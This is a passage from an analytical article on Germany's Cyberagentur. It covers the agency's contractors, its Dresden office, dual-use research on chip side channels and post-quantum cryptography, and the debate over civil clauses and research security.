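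AISEC takes the defender's side in these simulations. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Sustainable reinforcement of cyber security and the rule of law*, the institute focuses especially on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model, because the copy can help prepare other attacks.

The Bundeswehr University Munich belongs to a separate consortium, INSIDE, which looks for manipulation in AI that processes text and network data. The consortium also includes the University of Twente in the Netherlands and the FZI research centre. In the third project, FORAImobility, the car parts manufacturer ZF and legal researchers from the University of Konstanz study self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems.

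The same organisations turn up in several projects. Atos, AISEC and IAIS work together in FIS and in the project that probably belongs to RSML. Experience with one competition should help a team prepare for the next, which may make it harder for newcomers to win.

Some contractors also have links to the agency's boards. AISEC's director sits on the scientific advisory board, and a member of the supervisory board comes from the Mannheim University of Applied Sciences, which appears to be one of the INSIDE partners. Hummert says a scientific council discusses topics and helps narrow them down. There is no sign that either board member took part in choosing contractors, but the agency could remove doubts by publishing its rules on conflicts of interest.

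### Ties outside the agency and the office in Dresden

Some research institutions have their own contacts with the security authorities. Fraunhofer FKIE, which does defence research near Bonn, agreed to cooperate with the Bundeswehr cyber command in 2018, two years before the agency was founded. The Bundeswehr University Munich falls under the defence ministry. For both, the agency is an additional client. A civilian university without such connections may find the agency's contacts more valuable.

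The agency now has a project office in Dresden, close to Saxony's institutes. The office began work with a small team in June 2024, according to the Cyberagentur (2026), and took over ÖvIT in January 2025.

The official opening in June 2026 brought the agency together with TU Dresden, the universities of applied sciences in Dresden and Mittweida, local research institutes, chip manufacturers and the BSI's branch in Freital. The office puts the staff who manage Formula-V in the same city as the Barkhausen Institut and TU Dresden, which work on the programme. It also gives other local institutes a chance to hear about topics early and find partners for a bid. The agency has not announced any money reserved for Saxony, and only one of the five ÖvIT projects has a Saxon leader.

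### What institutes gain and what they risk

The agency attracts researchers mainly by funding work that might fail. Its competitions usually have budgets of 20 to 50 million euros, according to Science|Business. Researchers with a smaller idea can enter an annual competition with a two-page proposal and win 100,000 euros to develop it.

Contractors also gain access to authorities that rarely discuss their needs in public. Besides the jury members in RSML, the agency has what it calls "connectors" in the military, police and intelligence services, who pass on project ideas. Hummert says the Bundeswehr's ideas are often not feasible, so researchers can expect the agency to question a request before it becomes a tender.

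Teams that do not win the competitions still put a lot of work into them. In RSML, only three of the eleven initial concepts led to a research contract, and in FIS three of nine. The agency pays for some of the preparation. The University of Hamburg received 100,000 euros to develop its HSK concept and then about 2.5 million for the next phase, according to Universität Hamburg's *2,5 Millionen Euro*. But the RSML budget starts with phase 2, so the teams probably paid for their short concepts themselves.

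The agency can still drop teams that win. Phase 3 of RSML lasted a year, while a doctorate in Germany usually takes at least three, so a university that hires doctoral students for such a project needs other money in case its team is dropped. A large institute can move its staff to another project more easily.

Contractors say little in public about these disadvantages. Philip Sperl, a department head at Fraunhofer AISEC, says the FIS project improves confidence in AI and creates a basis for systems that stand up to forensic and legal examination, but he does not comment on the contract or the selection process. Science|Business asked several of the agency's teams what they thought of the process, and none would say. They may have been bound by confidentiality, but teams hoping to reach the next phase also have little reason to criticise their client.

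AISEC has joined at least two of the agency's programmes and probably a third, so it presumably finds the terms acceptable. In each case another organisation leads the project and handles most of the paperwork.

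## Civilian and military use of the same research

The institutes that work for the agency serve both the interior and defence ministries, so their results may go to a power company, a police force or the Bundeswehr. Arguments about such dual-use research, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, easily confuse the distinction between civilian and military users with the one between protecting one's own systems and getting into someone else's.

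| | Protective use | Offensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | An energy supplier secures its control room | Police investigators read a suspect's locked phone |
| Military | The Bundeswehr encrypts its radio traffic | The cyber command disrupts an opponent's network |

A civilian authority can therefore use research offensively, and an army can use it purely for protection. Critics of military research may accept the police example, but critics of state hacking may object equally to both examples.

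### Side channels

Two of the agency's programmes, SCA-QS and SCA4PQC, show how closely civilian and military uses are connected. Both deal with side channels, through which a device leaks information while it works, for example through its power use, its magnetic field or the time it takes. A chip that encrypts data does slightly different work depending on the secret key, so its power use also varies slightly. Someone who measures these variations may be able to work out the key without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

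An engineer who wants to harden the chip has to find the same leaks first, and then change the chip or its software so that the leaked signals no longer depend on the key.

The Cyberagentur put the SCA-QS programme out to tender in June 2024. The agency's *Quantum sensors as the key to new security strategies* describes the subject as the use of quantum sensors "to attack encryption in microchips". These sensors use quantum effects to measure some things, such as electromagnetic fields, more precisely than ordinary instruments can. According to the agency's *Side-Channel Attacks with Quantum Sensing (SCA-QS)*, the programme brings together two research fields that otherwise do not overlap. The contractors first compare the new sensors with existing methods, then develop the promising ones and demonstrate them in a laboratory, at technology readiness level (TRL) 3 or 4. The agency accepted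 bids from the EU, Switzerland, NATO members and NATO's partners, including Japan and South Korea.

The agency says SCA-QS could also make microchips more secure. This is plausible, since manufacturers need to know whether better sensors will expose keys that are now safe. But the agency also wants the technology to be usable in real security-critical situations, and it does not say who would use it. A forensic laboratory, for example, might use it to read a seized device.

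The published descriptions also leave open whether a contractor who found a serious weakness in a common chip would have to tell the manufacturer. The BSI and ZITiS could well disagree about this.

SCA4PQC starts from the defender's position. A powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and post-quantum cryptography is a family of newer methods that should withstand one. Even a mathematically sound method can fail if the chip running it leaks the key. In the Cyberagentur's *Side-channel resistance in post-quantum cryptology (SCA4PQC)*, the agency therefore asks for methods that resist both mathematical attacks and all common side-channel attacks. Three projects are working on this:

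| Project | Who does the work | What it should protect |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP-CSP | The company cryptosolutions | Cloud and desktop systems |
| SPARTAQUS | A Bundeswehr university with the French company eShard | Smart cards |
| QUEST | BearingPoint with two German universities of applied sciences, NTU Singapore and Chelpis | Processors in networked everyday devices |

The smart cards in SPARTAQUS are the kind used in German identity cards and electronic passports, according to the Cyberagentur's *Resilience for the cryptography of tomorrow*. A military university is thus helping to protect documents that civilians carry, with money from a company that the defence ministry helps to direct.

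Protective research such as QUEST also produces new attacks. The Cyberagentur's *Resilience for the Cryptography of Tomorrow* (2026) describes a red team and a blue team that build on each other's work, as in RSML. The teams also study attacks that combine side channels with deliberately caused faults in the chip. They plan to provide their methods as an open test environment, which would help manufacturers everywhere but also be available to attackers. The open environment and the partner in Singapore, which is outside both the EU and NATO, suggest that the agency does not regard this project as especially secret.

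### The agency's case for dual use

The Cyberagentur argues that the state should pay only once for research that both civilian and military bodies can use. In its annual report, it points out that a state or a criminal group may be behind an attack on critical infrastructure. The police, the domestic intelligence service and the Bundeswehr can use the same technology to fend it off. Germany often funds civilian and military research separately and so pays twice, which the agency calls a "No-Go" when public money is short. It says its joint mandate from the two ministries ensures that results reach both sides.

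The point about attackers is hard to dispute, because a power grid operator usually cannot tell at first who is attacking and needs the same tools either way. The point about money is less certain, because the agency refers to "many studies" of Germany's failure to exploit dual use but names none of them there, and it does not estimate what separate funding costs.

Joint funding probably saves most at an early stage. For example, the agency is paying the Cottbus start-up Zander Labs 30 million euros to develop a headset that reads signals from the wearer's brain without surgery. The agency describes an air traffic controller who becomes drowsy after lunch and a machine that detects this and adapts. A soldier watching a radar screen could have the same problem, so developing the sensor twice would make little sense. Finished products would have different requirements, since an employer would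 have to satisfy data protection rules and the Bundeswehr would need equipment that works in the field.

The Cyberagentur's strategy for 2026 to 2030 makes dual use a way of choosing topics. The agency calls dual use a "guiding principle" and says it will develop research questions that address both civilian and military applications. It describes this focus as much stronger than in its strategy for 2022 to 2025. The agency should therefore have less reason to fund a topic that interests only one of its two ministries.

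The Cyberagentur does not emphasise dual use equally in all its material. Its slides of January 2026 list ten strategic principles without mentioning dual use, although they commit the agency to the needs of internal and external security. This commitment is similar to dual use but not identical, because civilian use can also mean use by hospitals, companies and private citizens.

The Cyberagentur's May 2026 EU procurement notice for AkoS, the planned programme on updating complex systems, lists the agency's legal type as "Defence contractor" and its activity as "Defence". However, its legal basis is the EU's general procurement directive, not the separate one for defence and security contracts. The defence labels are weak evidence about the research itself, but a university lawyer checking whether a contract is civilian would see them near the top of the notice.

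### Objections and replies

Reinhold wrote in 2019 that no civilian use of the agency's projects was planned and that the results would mainly serve the intelligence services and the military. The Cyberagentur's FAQ partly supports him, as it says the agency's technologies are meant primarily to help security authorities, the armed forces and the intelligence services. But several programmes now have more civilian uses than he expected. Identity cards and cloud services are civilian, as are many of the power and transport networks that HSK is meant to protect.

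Reinhold also asked why the two ministries needed joint research when the research or economics ministry could fund civilian measures. The agency's argument about paying twice justifies joint research only for technology that both sides need.

His concern about democratic control has proved more durable. German law separates the tasks of the authorities and the intelligence services, and he doubted whether parliament could properly oversee their joint research in a limited company. Parliament does have some access, since two of its members sit on the supervisory board and its groups can question the government. The public has less. In January 2026 the Bundesregierung (2026), the federal government, answered a set of questions from the Greens about security research. It classified its answers on three points:

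- how the agency protects secrets
- how much it has spent on armaments and how much on security
- how much money it received, and from which ministries

The government sent these answers to parliament separately, arguing that such details, taken together, could reveal the armed forces' future capabilities. It applied the same argument to the agency's funding, although the agency publishes its annual budget on its website.

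Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the agency's work is mainly military. For a programme like SCA4PQC, the distinction between civilian and military work might matter little, because the same protected chip could go into a passport or a military radio. The agency lists transparency as one of its principles and points to its annual reports, podcasts and events, but Science|Business reports that it "deliberately keeps a low profile", behind large gates and security cameras.

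Wolfgang Liebert, a retired professor at BOKU University in Vienna, made a broader case against dual-use funding to the Bundestag's research committee in *Stellungnahme zum Thema „Forschungssicherheit“* (2025). He accepted that some dual use is unavoidable. Rocketry began as a largely military field and found civilian uses, while microelectronics spread from civilian to military use. He objected to funding that deliberately aims for both civilian and military uses, which German ministries had already tried in the 1980s. He did not name the Cyberagentur, but its new guiding principle fits his description.

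Liebert argued that such funding deliberately creates grey areas. Researchers who do not lead a project may not know where it is heading, so they cannot decide whether to take part in military work. Secrecy, staff checks and limits on foreign partners then spread to universities that previously did not need them. He also saw a double standard, because Germany can hardly condemn dual use in other countries as abuse while promoting it at home.

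The agency's main contractors must at least know who their client is, but a doctoral student further down the chain may not, especially in a project like DFKI's with Atos. Liebert's warning about destabilising new weapons applies less directly to research on encryption, although the agency's topics also include uncrewed systems and robotics.

A defender of the agency could reply that the grey area exists whether or not anyone funds it, as the work on side channels shows. Liebert holds that the state should still keep civilian and military research apart as far as possible.

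### Whether the agency rules out offensive research

Most of the agency's published programmes are protective, with SCA-QS the clearest exception, so they do not support Reinhold's fear of a focus on spying and disruption. But some projects are secret, and the agency does not rule out offensive research in its FAQ, slides or strategy announcement.

The FAQ comes closest to defining a limit, asking which capabilities Germany needs to "recognize threats from and in cyberspace, prevent them and respond appropriately". An appropriate response could mean restoring a backup or disabling the attacker's server. The slides promise responsible conduct based on values but do not explain what this excludes. In 2019, the Bundesregierung told parliament that the planned agency's results would go to the federal government, but it set no limit on their use.

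Even an explicit promise to do only defensive research might not rule out work on offensive techniques. In heise online's *Interior Minister wants to enable "defensive strikes" against cyberattacks*, Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, announces a law that would let German authorities disable attackers' systems abroad, and he calls this "purely defensive". The security authorities would develop the necessary capabilities and could ask the Cyberagentur for research. By Dobrindt's definition, a study of ways to break into foreign servers could then count as defence.

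In a statement published by the think tank interface, Sven Herpig criticises the ministry's draft for greatly increasing the government's powers while neglecting transparency and resilience. His criticism concerns the authorities that would use these powers, but it is also relevant to the Cyberagentur, because what those authorities may do with its findings matters more as their powers grow.

### Civil clauses and academic freedom

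Many German universities and research institutes have a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. Before bidding for a Cyberagentur contract, a university with such a clause has to decide whether it allows the work, which can depend on the wording. A university committed to "peaceful" research might agree to protect a military network, while one that allows only "civilian" research might refuse. If the clause also restricts who the client can be, even work on identity cards could be a problem, because the defence ministry helps to direct the agency.

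Federal policy has moved against these clauses. According to Liebert, the research ministry told parliament in May 2023 that institutions were free to adopt them under the constitution's guarantee of academic freedom. In March 2024 the ministry published a position paper that he regards as a plan to undermine them. The engineering academy acatech and others had been calling for the clauses to be abolished since 2022.

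Bavaria has banned civil clauses. According to the left-wing daily junge Welt, a court rejected a challenge to what appears to be this ban, but said the ban did not entitle military bodies to take research on their own authority.

Supporters and opponents of civil clauses can both appeal to academic freedom. A civil clause lets a university choose the direction of its research, but it may also stop a professor from accepting a legal contract. Liebert thinks the clauses help individual researchers, who would otherwise have to judge a doubtful project alone. He wants universities to discuss such projects with specialists in arms control, ethics and the effects of technology.

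There appears to be no public case of a civil clause stopping or changing a contract with the agency. The clauses may rarely affect its research, but a university that feels bound by one can also decide not to bid, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

### Research security and the right to publish

Hummert, the agency's research director, gave evidence for the same Bundestag hearing as Liebert, on 5 November 2025, and drew very different conclusions. He argued that foreign spies and hackers already target German research and that weak protection also makes security-relevant research harder to carry out. Hummert (2025), in *Stellungnahme von Prof. Dr. Christian Hummert zum Fachgespräch*, made six proposals:

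- Public funders should support security-relevant research only at institutions that meet a minimum standard, such as the BSI's catalogue of basic protection measures for research institutions.
- An independent national body of researchers and officials should advise on research security.
- This body should keep an up-to-date list of sensitive technologies.
- It should also list foreign institutions that make risky partners.
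- Every university and research institute should have a research security commission, similar to an ethics commission, and a permanent contact person.
- Researchers should not damage their careers by leaving security-relevant results unpublished.

The first proposal would give the BSI considerable indirect influence, because institutions that failed to meet its standard could not get funding. Large institutes could probably absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small university. The public does not know how far the Cyberagentur already demands such protection from its contractors, because the government classified its answer about the agency's security measures.

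Hummert wants to attach the national body to the research, interior or defence ministry. He argues that the intelligence services hold much of the necessary knowledge and cannot share all of it with universities. This is a practical reason, but this arrangement would also limit scientists' ability to challenge a decision whose grounds they may not see. Two of the three ministries direct his own agency, which would benefit if more universities could take on sensitive contracts.

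Liebert would avoid most of these controls by keeping military work out of universities that do not yet do it. This would do little for a civilian laboratory with valuable results and poor computer security. Some of Hummert's measures would help such a laboratory even if it never worked for a ministry.

The proposal on careers addresses a problem for researchers bound by the agency's secrecy rules. Universities and funders judge researchers largely by their publications, so someone who spends years on secret work may have little to show for it. Hummert points to the United States as a possible model but does not explain how its system works. A German university could give credit for a confidential report, but it would need reviewers cleared to read it. An appointment committee abroad would have no reason to give the same credit.

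In September 2026, before a panel discussion at TU Dresden, the Cyberagentur (2026) quoted Hummert as saying that research needs protection "without unnecessarily restricting academic freedom" (translated). Researchers and security officials may well disagree about which restrictions are necessary.

In cryptography, secrecy can defeat the purpose of research. Specialists trust an encryption method largely because many others have tried in public to break it. The agency argues in its annual report that countries with their own research results can influence international encryption standards. If the SCA4PQC teams could not publish, they would have little to contribute to those standards, and manufacturers would have less reason to adopt their protections.
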